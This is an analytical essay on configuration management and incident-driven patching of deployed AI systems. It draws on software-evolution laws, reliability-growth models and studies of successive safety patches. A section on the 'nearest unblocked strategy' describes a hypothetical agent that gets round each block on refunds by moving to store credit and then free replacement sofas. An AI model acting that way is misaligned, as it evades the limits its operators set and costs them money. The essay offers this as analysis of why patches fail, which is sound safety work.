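# Configuration control and the accumulation of incident-driven patches in deployed AI systems

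## What configuration control means for a deployed AI system

Configuration control is the process by which an organisation proposes, assesses, approves, carries out and records changes to a system it manages. It is part of an engineering discipline called configuration management. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the discipline as covering products from cars to pharmaceuticals. Configuration management assumes that products keep changing after launch, and that an organisation that loses track of the changes no longer knows what it is running. NASA warns its engineers that poor configuration management can put unsafe products into use.

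AI systems change unusually often. When a chatbot fails with a customer, the developer can add a sentence to its instructions, tighten a filter, retrain the model or change the software around it, sometimes within the hour. It is an open question whether accumulating these quick fixes simply improves the system or makes it less well understood and less safe.

In an invented example, a furniture shop puts a support chatbot on its website, using a language model rented from an AI company. In February the staff test, approve and record one exact combination of model, instructions and software. In March the chatbot offers a refund on a two-year-old sofa, so the shop adds an instruction to check the purchase date before mentioning refunds. In April a customer gets bad advice about mixing cleaning products, and an engineer adds a filter that blocks any reply naming a household chemical. Customers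 complain that the filter also blocks ordinary advice on cleaning leather, so the engineer adds an exception. In May the chatbot loses order numbers in long conversations, and a developer changes the software to carry forward a summary of earlier messages. In June a bereaved customer gets a breezy reply, and the shop starts sending messages that mention death or illness to a second, more careful model.

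Each of the five fixes resolves the complaint that prompted it. But the second model runs on a copy of the instructions from February, before the refund sentence was added, so when a widow asks for her money back on a two-year-old sofa, the chatbot agrees.

The shop's *configuration* is everything that determines how the chatbot behaves: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions, filters, software and settings. Each part that the shop identifies and tracks separately is a *configuration item*. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any user message, and the *harness* is the software around the model that manages its context, tools, memory and settings. The *baseline* is the state the staff approved in February, against which they compare later changes. All five fixes are *incident-driven patches*, changes made to a deployed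 system in response to a particular failure or complaint. The blocked leather advice and the widow's refund are *regressions*, losses of performance or safety that a change causes in something that worked before. Going back to the February state would be a *rollback*, and would bring back the original faults. *Predictability* is how well the shop's tests before a change forecast the chatbot's behaviour after it. The *safety margin* is the distance between measured behaviour and the limit beyond which it counts as unsafe.

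### The four tasks of configuration management

ISO's *Quality management — Guidelines for configuration management* (2017) lists four tasks that follow an initial plan: identification, change control, status accounting and audit. SAE's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), the current edition of the American industry standard EIA-649, lists five functions because it also counts planning.

Identification means choosing the configuration items, giving each a unique name and version, and fixing the baseline. Johnson and colleagues ask for enough information about every item to rebuild it from scratch. The shop failed at this step because nobody listed the second copy of the system prompt as an item, so nobody updated it.

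Change control governs the move from one baseline to the next. Johnson and colleagues divide it into nine steps: request the change, record the request, decide whether it needs control, analyse its effect on security, test it, approve it, implement it, verify the implementation and close the request. Under the ISO guidelines, the approver first checks that the change is necessary, that its consequences are acceptable, and that the documentation and implementation plan are in order. The NIST handbook adds that at least one authorised person other than the requester must vet the change. Incident-driven patches strain this procedure because they are rushed. The handbook says that an emergency may leave no time for the nine steps, but it still calls for the approving board to review the change as soon as practical afterwards. Teams can easily skip that review once the complaints have stopped.

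Organisations usually scrutinise big changes most closely. NASA, for instance, separates "major" changes, which affect things like safety, cost or connected products, from "minor" ones. But with a language model, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes how the company added two short sentences to its coding tool's system prompt to limit the length of replies. A later, broader evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance on two models.

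Status accounting is the formal record of the configuration, proposed changes, and the progress of approved changes. With a good record, the shop could say exactly what was running at any given time. Legal duties to document changes depend on the same record. *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a common failure in which teams collect complaints and quality scores but never tie them to a particular version of the prompt, so they cannot tell which change moved the score. At the lowest level of AWS's five-level maturity scale, staff edit prompts by hand in each environment and keep no version history, so they have no earlier version to restore.

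Auditors check that the system meets its requirements and that the documents describe the actual system. Between audits, monitoring checks that the running configuration still matches the approved baseline. Either would have found the shop's stale prompt if someone had listed it.

It is less certain how well this applies to AI. The NIST handbook cautions that a change to one item may affect others, but in ordinary software engineers can usually trace which component calls which. They can't trace a system prompt this way, because any sentence can in principle change how the model treats any other. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts the four tasks to AI agents. It treats prompts, models, tools, policies and workflows as configuration items and defines a release baseline as a fixed set of item versions. Of the five commercial platforms the paper compares,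 all keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in, unchangeable baseline for the whole configuration. Quessadda-Vial is proposing a model to fill that gap, and so has an interest in the result. The distinction between versioning prompts and recording the whole configuration still holds, because a complete history of the shop's prompt would not show which filter and routing rule were running beside it.

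### The configuration items of an AI product

NIST has begun adapting its general security controls to AI, and it lists model weights and configuration settings among the components those controls should cover. A current AI product has at least eight kinds of configuration item. The speeds of change given below are rough and assume no formal review.

| Item | Who can change it | How fast | What outsiders can see |
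|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider | Weeks or months to train; minutes to swap versions | Announced releases; otherwise only altered behaviour |
| System prompt | Provider or deploying company, each for its own product | Minutes | Sometimes a notice; the wording only if someone publishes or extracts it |
| Filters | Provider and deploying company | Minutes to hours | Blocked replies, rarely the rule behind them |
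| Harness | Product engineers | Hours to days | A version number, if the software runs on the user's machine |
| Tool permissions | Deploying company, sometimes the user | Minutes | The permissions that users grant themselves |
| Model routing (which model answers which message) | Usually the provider | Minutes | Sometimes the name of the active model |
| Sampling code (picks each next word from the model's probabilities) | Provider | Days | Almost nothing |
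| Serving hardware | Provider or its cloud supplier | Days to weeks | Almost nothing |

The furniture shop controls perhaps half of this list. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address to which customers send requests. A customer who notices different behaviour cannot tell which of these changed, or whether anything did. In their own trial, a database function generated by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change to the infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and randomness would explain the result about as well. A 2025 incident report by Anthropic, which they cite, provides better evidence. It describes faults that included misrouting of up to 16% of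 requests and stray characters in the output, all without any change to the interface customers used.

Change control inside the shop would miss such events. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release of a new model version is not a change event within the deploying institution, yet it invalidates the baseline its monitoring relies on. The paper proposes suspending the affected agent until it passes validation again, which a bank might accept but a furniture shop probably would not.

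Providers publish some information about configuration changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new "personality" system prompt for one ChatGPT model in January 2026 but did not include its text. The notes also report that on 10 January OpenAI lowered two of the settings that control how long a model thinks before it answers, and unintentionally lowered a third, which it restored on 4 February. For those 25 days, users who had picked the longer setting got less thinking time than they had asked for, and OpenAI explained this only when it fixed the error.

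### Patches and other kinds of change

A count of changes is a poor measure of accumulated patches unless it separates the changes by cause. Some changes are driven by incidents, such as OpenAI's rollback of a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deployment, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Others are planned upgrades, such as the launch of a new flagship model in July 2026 or the scheduled retirement of older ones. Efficiency changes aim to improve speed or reduce cost. In March 2026, Anthropic began clearing the model's older reasoning from idle sessions so that they would resume faster, but a bug made the model forgetful. Unauthorised edits bypass configuration control, as in the NIST handbook's example of a technician who installs a router for a test and forgets to remove it.

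Some changes are harder to classify. Anthropic also lowered its coding tool's default reasoning effort that March because users had complained that the screen appeared to freeze. This looks like an efficiency change because its purpose was speed, but it was an incident-driven patch because complaints triggered it. Classifying changes by trigger is better here, since the concern is what developers do under pressure from complaints, but public changelogs often omit the trigger.

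### Three claims that data could test

The worry about accumulation bundles together three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

Developers lose configuration control as patches accumulate and their records stop matching the running system. An auditor could measure this by picking 100 past conversations at random and asking the developer to identify the exact version of every configuration item behind each reply. A developer who can do this for 98 conversations in February but only 80 in June is losing control, even if every reply was harmless.

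Developers can measure loss of predictability by comparing forecasts with test results. Before each change, the developer writes down a forecast, say that 1.0% of replies will contain an error, and afterwards measures the real figure. If that is 1.6%, the forecast missed by 0.6 percentage points. The claim is that such misses grow with the number of patches since the last full baseline. Anthropic's limit on reply length is a single example of a miss, since several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Forecasts also need to cover separate kinds of task, because an average can rise while particular tasks that used to work begin to fail, which researchers call "negative flips". Chishti and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for this reason, for example 95% of database code passing its tests and no security violations. The distance from each threshold can then serve as a safety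 margin.

The claim about lost safety margin has the most direct consequences. A system can lose its margin without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Suppose the furniture shop sets a limit of 2.0% on replies that could lose a customer money or harm their health, and approves any patch that raises the rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points over the previous version. The chemical filter, for example, might also suppress some useful warnings.

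| Version | Unsafe replies | Change from previous version | Margin below the 2.0% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February baseline | 0.8% | – | 1.2 points |
| Refund sentence | 1.0% | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chemical filter | 1.3% | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| Leather exception | 1.6% | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| Conversation summary | 1.8% | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 2.1% | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Every patch passes the shop's rule, but the chatbot ends up over the limit. The shop could have caught this by checking each version against the limit. Comparing each version only with the one before it is the comparison least likely to reveal the trend, because random error in the tests hides small steps. If each test run uses 1,000 fresh questions, the standard error on the difference between one version and the next is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points at these failure rates, so a rise of 0.3 points is hard to distinguish from random error.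 Between the February baseline and the last version, the standard error is about 0.53 points, so the rise of 1.3 points is about 2.4 standard errors and would probably stand out.

The opposing hypothesis is that patching works. Each fix removes a real fault, the developer learns from each incident what to test next time, and the system improves despite occasional regressions, which the developer soon repairs. Some evidence supports this. Drew Breunig, writing for the publisher O'Reilly, examined a leaked system prompt of 16,739 words for Anthropic's Claude and found many lines that read like hotfixes, such as an instruction to count letters one at a time. Those lines were gone from the next model's prompt, and the new model could count letters without them. Breunig concludes that training had absorbed the fixes, though he infers this from outside and reports trying only one of the old trick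 questions. If he is right, new models periodically clear away old patches, at least those in the prompt. The new prompt also contained a new hotfix, against flattery, so patches had begun to accumulate again.

Telling the two hypotheses apart requires a log of every change and its trigger, and a fixed set of tests that is run on every version and covers much more than the faults the patches were meant to fix. If accumulation does harm, regressions per patch should rise with the number of patches since the last baseline and fall after a clean-up. If patching works, regressions per patch should stay flat or decline while the total number of faults drops. Planned upgrades provide a comparison group. If they cause regressions just as often, the problem is change in general and has little to do with reacting to incidents.

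Developers also need an experiment to tell whether harm came from one bad change or from several changes combined. The usual test is an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect. The shop's June routing rule caused the widow's refund error only in combination with the March patch. Removing the rule makes the error disappear, so an ablation alone would make the rule look like a plain mistake. Adding the rule by itself to the February baseline would have broken nothing, because the two copies of the prompt were identical then. A developer therefore has to test each patch alone on the old baseline as well as removing it from the current system, which is possible only if someone kept the old baseline.

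## Theory of whether repeated fixes make a system better or worse

The hypotheses that patching degrades a system and that it gradually perfects it both go back to software engineering in the 1970s. Much of the pessimistic view began at IBM. Meir Lehman studied the company's programming process in 1968 and later analysed the growth of its mainframe operating system, OS/360. Over about twenty years he developed eight laws from his observations. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996), he restricts them to programs that do a job in the real world, a class that plainly includes chatbots.

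| Law | Content |
|---|---|
| Continuing change | Developers must keep adapting a program in use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity grows as a program evolves, unless someone works to hold it down |
| Self-regulation | The process of change regulates itself, and its measurements roughly follow a bell curve |
| Stable work rate | The average rate of effective work on a program stays constant over its life |
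| Conservation of familiarity | Each release contains about as much new material as the last |
| Continuing growth | A program needs more and more functions to keep its users satisfied |
| Declining quality | Users see quality fall unless developers maintain the program rigorously and adapt it to its surroundings |
| Feedback system | Development is a feedback process with many loops, and anyone trying to improve it must treat it as one |

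The second and seventh laws matter most here. In Lehman's account, complexity grows because developers lay change upon change, and the links between parts multiply in no particular pattern. A team that puts effort into tidying up has less left for new functions, so growth slows either way. Quality declines because every program has assumptions about the world built into it, and the world changes. The furniture shop's chemical filter, for example, rested on the assumption that a reply naming a household chemical is dangerous, and customers with leather sofas soon proved it wrong. Nobody knows in advance which assumption will fail next, so behaviour becomes less certain even if no one touches the program. The laws therefore imply that a system gets worse whether developers keep patching it or stop.

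Lehman's evidence was thin. He had studied about five systems, with about twenty data points at best, and he conceded that he did not yet have statistically significant support. He defended the laws as an emerging theory based on knowledge of how organisations work as well as on the data. Researchers who later tested the laws on 30 open-source web applications found significant support for continuing change and continuing growth, but the law of increasing complexity did not hold. The word "unless" in that law also makes it hard to test. If complexity stays flat, a defender can reply that somebody must have been tidying up, so nobody can refute the law without measuring the tidying separately.

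### How often fixes go wrong

Lehman's argument concerns structure. A more direct approach is to count how many repairs go wrong. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, which draws on his experience with OS/360, Brooks (1975) put the chance that a fix introduces another defect at 20 to 50%. He gave no data for this range, but he offered two reasons why fixes go wrong. The first is that a fault shows up as a local failure even when its causes and consequences run through the whole system, so a quick repair fixes only the visible part. The second is that the person making the repair is usually not the one who wrote the code. He argued that, in principle, a team should rerun every earlier test after each fix.

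Later counts of faulty fixes were mostly lower. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites a 1984 study of faults in IBM's software, by Edward Adams of IBM, as finding that one correction in seven was itself faulty. The software consultant Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), puts the rate at roughly 7% for repairs in general and more than 20% for very complex and badly structured programs.

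The most careful of these studies, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), sampled fixes to bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and one commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run, the figure was 39%. Developers who had never touched the files made 27% of the incorrect fixes, which fits Brooks's point about who makes repairs. An engineer at the furniture shop who adds sentences to the instructions of a rented model that someone else trained is in a similar position.

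In a simple model, each fix introduces an average of q new faults. Repairing N original faults creates qN new ones, repairing those creates q²N more, and so on. The total number of fixes is N + qN + q²N + …, which equals N/(1 − q) when q is below 1. A hundred faults take 125 fixes at q = 0.2 and 200 at q = 0.5. At q = 1, each fix on average replaces the fault it removes, so the expected number of fixes is infinite. Above 1, the expected number of faults grows with each round of repairs. The formula also covers failed fixes if each counts as introducing one fault, because the old fault still has to be repaired.

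| Source of the rate | q | Fixes needed for 100 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, repairs in general | 0.07 | 108 |
| Adams, as cited by Hatton | 0.14 | 117 |
| Yin and colleagues, all sampled fixes | 0.148–0.244 | 117–132 |
| Yin and colleagues, concurrency bugs | 0.39 | 164 |
| Brooks, no data given | 0.2–0.5 | 125–200 |

None of these rates is close to 1, which suggests that patching ordinary software removes more faults than it introduces, though it takes 8 to 64% more fixes than it would if no fix caused a new fault. The furniture shop's five patches caused two regressions, so its q is 0.4, but five patches are far too few for a reliable estimate.

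A run of bad fixes is weaker evidence of decay than it looks. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes sequences in which fixing one regression causes another, whose fix may cause a third. If each fix has probability q of introducing a fault, and never introduces more than one, chance will produce three faulty fixes in a row for 0.8% of original faults at q = 0.2 and for 12.5% at q = 0.5. A developer who fixes many faults will therefore see such chains even if q has not changed in years.

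For patching to wear a system out, q, the average number of new faults each fix introduces, has to rise. Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady believed it does. Brooks reports their view that teams spend more and more of their time on flaws introduced by earlier fixes, until fixing no longer reduces the number of faults. Suppose a system has 100 faults and q starts at 0.2, rising by 0.005 with every fix because each one makes the system slightly harder to understand. After 160 fixes, about 36 faults remain, but q has reached 1 and the count begins to climb again. If q rises by only 0.002 per fix, the team clears all the faults after about 155 fixes.

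The two futures would be hard to tell apart from early records. The first 40 fixes introduce about 12 new faults in the bad case and about 10 in the good one, a difference that any team would put down to luck. This makes comparisons between young products close to useless. It also gives some support to Lehman's "unless", because a periodic clean-up that lowers q again could determine which of the two futures a team gets.

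### Reliability growth

Engineers who expected repairs to improve software built models to predict how fast it would improve, mainly to decide when to release it. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, one of the earliest, a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate, φ. Whenever a fault causes a failure, the team removes it instantly and perfectly. The failure rate before the i-th failure is then φ(N − i + 1), so each repair lowers it by φ.

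If a program has 100 faults that each cause one failure per 100 days, it fails about once a day at first and once every two days after 50 repairs. The last fault takes about 100 days to cause a failure. The expected time to clear all the faults is 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 519 days. Progress slows with each repair, but the failure rate can only go down.

Few people believe that repair is perfect, and later modellers have dropped that assumption. *Software Reliability Growth Model Considering Imperfect Debugging and Fault Removal Efficiency* (Samal, 2025) allows for new faults that arise during debugging and for a testing team that learns as it works. If the new faults resemble the old ones, adding q to the older model means that each fix lowers the failure rate by φ(1 − q) on average. Optimists and pessimists can therefore use the same equation while disagreeing about how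 large q is and whether it stays constant.

Real records partly fit the optimistic curve. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) plots the rate of fixes before release for 53 versions of the Linux kernel. Most fixes come in the first few days, and the rate then declines roughly exponentially. But the rate can also fall because people stop finding the faults that remain, and very few people run a kernel before its release.

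Brooks passes on an observation by a researcher named Campbell that bug reports fall for several months after a release and then start climbing again. Campbell's explanation was that users had become skilled enough to try the harder features. Reports could rise this way without any bad fixes. Brooks adds in a note that his experienced friends were split about evenly on whether the reports ever fall again. A count of incidents in an AI product is a weak measure of whether fixes are making it worse for the same reason, since the count also rises when more people use the product or use it for harder things.

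Adams found that some faults cause failures far more often than others, a difference that both sides so far have ignored. As Hatton reports, around 2% of faults caused most of the failures that users saw, while a third in practice never caused any. Most of the benefit of repair therefore comes early, from fixing the few faults that often cause failures.

Late repairs can do more harm than good even when q is low. For example, a fault might spoil one conversation in ten million, and its fix might have a one-in-seven chance of introducing a fault that spoils one in a hundred thousand. The fix removes 0.1 bad conversations per million and adds an expected 1.4, so on average it reduces the number of faults but increases the number of failures. For this reason, Adams advised the typical user of long-established code to install most fixes only after running into the problem. His advice is harder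 to follow when the rare failure could kill someone, because then even a risky fix may be worth installing.

### Why learned systems may be harder to fix

All the measured rates above come from conventional code, and there is a good argument that q is higher for systems that learn. Sculley and colleagues at Google made this argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They called the problem entanglement and summarized it as "changing anything changes everything". For example, a model might use 100 input signals to predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Training sets the weight on each signal in light of all the others, so altering one signal may shift the best weights for the other 99. The same goes for changes to settings, training data and almost anything else an engineer might adjust.

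"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a problem similar to a stack of hotfixes. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. This is quick and easy, but the correction depends on the first model's particular errors, so improving the first model can make the combined system worse. After several such layers, a team may be unable to improve any part without harming the whole. A sentence in a system prompt that corrects one model's tendency has the same weakness, because it may overcorrect the next model.

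If a fix to an ordinary function can break any of the five functions that call it, each with a 3% chance, then q is 0.15. If a round of training touches 10,000 distinct behaviours, then q is 1 even if the chance of damaging each one is only one in 10,000. An engineer can check five functions after a fix, but most developers could not list the 10,000 behaviours, and nobody checks them all after every patch.

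These numbers are invented. Entanglement can also help the developer, because training a model on one failure can repair related failures that nobody has reported yet, which a change to ordinary code seldom does. Theory alone cannot settle whether entanglement spreads more damage or more repair, although researchers have begun to measure the forgetting that successive safety patches cause. The answer presumably differs by configuration item. A filter that runs after the model finishes its reply cannot change the weights, whereas a new sentence in the system prompt may affect any reply.

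### Migration towards the safety boundary

A system can also lose its safety margin through changes that all work as intended. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the classic account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), with disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl in mind. He described an organisation as operating within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid the first, and workers save effort to avoid the second. These pressures are constant, and staff feel their effects every day. Together they push the organisation towards the third boundary, which nobody can see until someone crosses it.

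Layers of defence make this worse. If a plant has three safeguards and one lapses, nothing happens, so the people who let it lapse get no warning. Each person's choice looks reasonable given what they know, and it may be reasonable as long as everyone else's safeguards are working.

Developers of AI products face this kind of lopsided pressure. A filter that blocks harmless questions brings complaints daily, while one that lets a dangerous answer through may cause one serious incident a year. Suppose the furniture shop loosens its rules each month in response to complaints, raising the rate of unsafe replies by 0.1 percentage points each time, and tightens them after each serious incident, lowering the rate by 0.5 points. Loosening adds 1.2 points a year. If more unsafe replies mean more serious incidents, the rate will climb until there are 2.4 such incidents a year, then settle because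 the tightening cancels the loosening, even though nobody at the shop chose that level.

The example also shows that, in Rasmussen's account, incident-driven patches can make a system either safer or less safe. Patches that follow safety incidents restore the margin, while patches that follow complaints about refusals, delay or cost reduce it. The net effect depends on the balance between the two kinds, which is another reason to record what triggered each change.

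Critics object that such accounts are hard to falsify. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find earlier decisions that traded safety for convenience, since every organisation makes such decisions all the time. If no accident has happened, a believer can say that the organisation is still heading towards one. The boundary becomes visible only after an accident, so the theory fits either outcome. I think the objection is right about the usual case study, which starts from a disaster and works backwards. It has much less force where a developer sets the limit in advance and measures the distance to it after each change, as the shop could with its 2.0% limit on unsafe replies. Rasmussen's account then predicts that the margin should shrink after changes prompted by complaints or costs, even when each change passed its own tests, and the measurements could show that prediction to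 be wrong.

### Reactive fixing and rare failures

*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) makes the fullest mathematical case against patching AI systems one incident at a time. It compares two ways of running a "flywheel", the industry's term for the loop in which a developer deploys a model, collects its errors and updates it. Most of the researchers work at the chipmaker Nvidia, and many of their examples come from self-driving cars.

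Chang and colleagues imagine a deployed model that fails in M scenarios, none of which the developer knows about yet. In each round, users encounter one scenario, chosen uniformly at random. If the model still fails there, a reactive developer tries to fix only that scenario and succeeds with probability p_R. The M scenarios fall into K groups of equal size, and those in a group share an underlying weakness. A proactive developer works out which weakness caused the failure and tries to fix the whole group, succeeding with probability p_P. They assume that p_P is lower than p_R because a broad repair is harder than a narrow one.

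Their Theorem 3.1 gives the expected number of rounds that the reactive developer needs to fix everything:

(M/p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

The reasoning takes two steps. When s scenarios remain unfixed, the chance that users hit one of them and the developer then fixes it is p_R × s/M, so the average wait is M/(p_R × s) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives the formula. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after the person who needs a complete set of cards and keeps drawing ones they already have. Theorem 3.2 is the same result with groups in place of scenarios:

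(K/p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

With 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups, p_R = 0.9 and p_P = 0.45, a group fix is half as likely to succeed as a fix for a single scenario. The reactive developer still needs about 8,300 rounds, and the proactive one about 500. The reactive developer fixes the first 900 scenarios in roughly 2,550 rounds and spends about 5,750 more on the last 100. The last scenario alone takes more than 1,100 rounds, nearly all of them spent waiting for it to occur.

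Setting the two formulas against each other gives the condition under which fixing groups wins. It needs fewer rounds whenever the ratio p_P/p_R is at least

K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.03, so a group fix would break even if it were about 3% as likely to succeed as a single patch.

Chang and colleagues also work out the backlog, meaning the errors that the developer has seen and failed to fix. For the reactive developer its expected size after t rounds is

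M × [(1 − p_R/M)^t − (1 − 1/M)^t]

The first term is the share of scenarios still unfixed and the second is the share that nobody has yet encountered, so the difference is what the developer knows about and has not solved. For the proactive developer it is

M × [(1 − p_P/K)^t − (1 − p_P/K − (1 − p_P)/M)^t]

Both backlogs rise at first and then fall. Chang and colleagues prove that if p_P/K exceeds p_R/M, the reactive backlog is larger from some point onwards.

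With the values above, the reactive developer's backlog peaks at about 39 errors and the proactive developer's at about 22, so the proactive peak is not orders of magnitude smaller, as the paper describes it. The backlogs differ more in how long they last. After 500 rounds, the proactive developer has about 3 known errors left to fix and the reactive developer has about 31.

Their formula implies that when every scenario forms its own group and the success rate is 0.45, the proactive backlog would peak at about 286, over seven times the reactive figure. This contradicts another of their remarks, that the proactive backlog is no worse than the reactive one even in this worst case. Bad grouping combined with harder fixes leaves a developer worse off than plain patching would.

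### What the result leaves open

The reactive flywheel is the Jelinski–Moranda model under another name, and the two give the same expected time when φ is replaced with p_R/M. Jelinski–Moranda is the optimists' model, in which the failure rate never rises. Chang and colleagues explicitly assume no catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. They mention that frequent retraining creates more chances for regressions, but their model includes no term for them. Because each patch in the model either helps or does nothing, a proof built on these assumptions can show that reactive fixing is slow, but not that it erodes safety.

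The slowness of reactive fixing is itself a problem if the remaining failures are dangerous. When the proactive developer finishes, after about 500 rounds, the reactive one still has around 640 of the 1,000 scenarios to fix. But the number of rounds exaggerates the difference in work, because many rounds bring up a scenario that the developer has already fixed, and no error occurs. Users run into about 1,111 errors under reactive fixing and 111 under proactive fixing, a ratio of ten, compared with nearly seventeen for rounds. A group fix could therefore cause up to ten times as many regressions per attempt before the proactive developer caused more of them overall. The model can't be used to determine whether broad fixes do cause more regressions.

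The assumption of even exposure is also strong, and Adams's data suggest it is wrong for ordinary software. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scenarios account for 60% of failures. A reactive developer would fix those 20 in about 130 rounds, removing more than half of all failures, but would then need some 20,000 more rounds to fix the rest. Uneven exposure therefore makes reactive fixing look better if the concern is the number of failures, but much worse if the concern is the rarest cases. Chang and colleagues say the assumption affects both policies uniformly, but they do not prove it.

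The model assumes that the developer knows which groups of scenarios share a cause, and I find this assumption the hardest to accept. In practice someone has to discover these groups. Chang and colleagues propose doing so with a "test space", a map of all the conditions in which the system has to perform well, based on design documents and safety requirements. They list six open problems in building and using one, including how to find the relevant factors and how to match an error to them. So the comparison is between a method that developers already use and one that nobody yet knows how to carry out in full.

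Chang and colleagues' main example has a similar problem. In 2023 a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in a fatal crash. They infer from the lack of later reports of such crashes that Tesla probably patched that specific scenario, then cite a 2025 case involving a stopped school bus as proof that the underlying weakness remained. But the lack of reports might equally reflect luck, a broader improvement or incomplete reporting. Judging by their headlines, the two news stories cited also involve different Tesla products, Autopilot in the first and Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the second, and the second story is about child-sized dummies. The example is therefore only a hypothetical illustration of narrow patching. Waymo's published record of incidents and recalls allows a better test of the same idea.

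Chang and colleagues accept that an urgent failure needs an immediate, targeted fix. They also say reactive fixing may be enough when the possible errors are few and can be listed, when the failures have no meaningful causes in common, or when fixing failures as a group is orders of magnitude harder than fixing them one at a time. For tasks with vague and shifting aims, such as generating memes that people will share, they concede that user feedback may be the best signal a developer has. A small support chatbot could well meet the first condition, but a general-purpose assistant or a self-driving car does not.

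### When a blocked behaviour comes back

In every model described so far, a fixed failure stays fixed unless a later change breaks it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), argued that some failures would return in a new form even if every patch worked. He called this the nearest unblocked strategy. If a system ranks its options by how well they serve some goal and its developers forbid the best one, it will move to the next best, which will often be the one most like the first.

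Suppose the furniture shop uses an AI agent, trained to maximise customer satisfaction, to handle complaints. The agent gives refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. When the shop blocks unauthorised refunds, the agent starts handing out store credit. When the shop blocks that too, the agent ships free replacement sofas. Every patch works and none causes a regression, so q is zero. Yet the shop keeps losing money, because the patches remove options without changing the agent's goal. The number of patches needed equals the number of unacceptable options that the agent ranks above the best acceptable one, which could be very large for a capable system with many options. The later options are also harder to notice, because the shop didn't think of them.

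The argument assumes that the system pursues a fairly stable goal across situations, compares many possible actions, and is capable enough to find the alternatives. It also assumes that the patch leaves the goal unchanged. That is true of a filter or a permission, less clearly true of an instruction, and may be false of retraining, which can change the goal. A chatbot that imitates helpful replies fits these assumptions poorly, but an agent rewarded in training for completing long tasks fits them better. The pattern can also appear in a system with no goal of its own, because users can search for the alternatives themselves. If a developer blocks one wording of a dangerous request, a determined user tries another.

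Chang and colleagues use a model in which fixing one scenario doesn't change how often the others occur. That assumption fails here because blocking one scenario makes its neighbours more common, so the total number of failures may hardly fall.

A developer who has kept the old baseline can tell these explanations apart by giving the baseline agent the same complaint that led to a free sofa. If the baseline agent also ships a free sofa, the fault was there from the start and nobody had come across it, which is the slow discovery that Chang and colleagues describe. If it gives a refund instead, the patches moved the behaviour from refunds to sofas. If it handles the complaint correctly, one of the patches has caused an ordinary regression.

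## Experiments that apply several safety patches to one model

Experiments on language models show that fixing one failure often undoes the fix for another, which Chang and colleagues' proof assumes never happens. Earlier fixes usually weakened when researchers trained safety patches one after another on the same model, wrote thousands of corrections into a model's weights, or fine-tuned a model several times in a row. It is harder to establish whether a patch does more harm to a model that already carries other patches than it would have done alone.

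### Ways to patch a model without retraining it

A *learned prefix* is a short block of numbers that the software places in front of every message. The model processes them like words, although they match no real words. Training adjusts only the prefix, so deleting it restores the old model exactly.

A *small adapter* is a set of extra weights that works alongside the model's own. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Operators can detach an adapter unless someone has merged it into the original weights. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built one without training. They compared a well-behaved model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and turned the difference into an adapter that fits other models built on the same base. Eight models derived from one small Llama model had lost 4.9 points of safety on average, and the adapter added 8.5.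 On a second family of models, gains in safety came with a larger rise in wrongly refused requests and a larger loss of general ability.

A *direct edit* applies a calculated change to a few weight matrices so that the model states one fact differently, such as the name of a company's director. *Further fine-tuning* continues the model's training on new examples. Both can overwrite the old weights, in which case a rollback requires a saved copy.

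### A single learned patch

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose learned prefixes as the equivalent of software patches between major releases of a model. Their patch for Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, contains 0.2 million numbers and takes up 4.71 MB.

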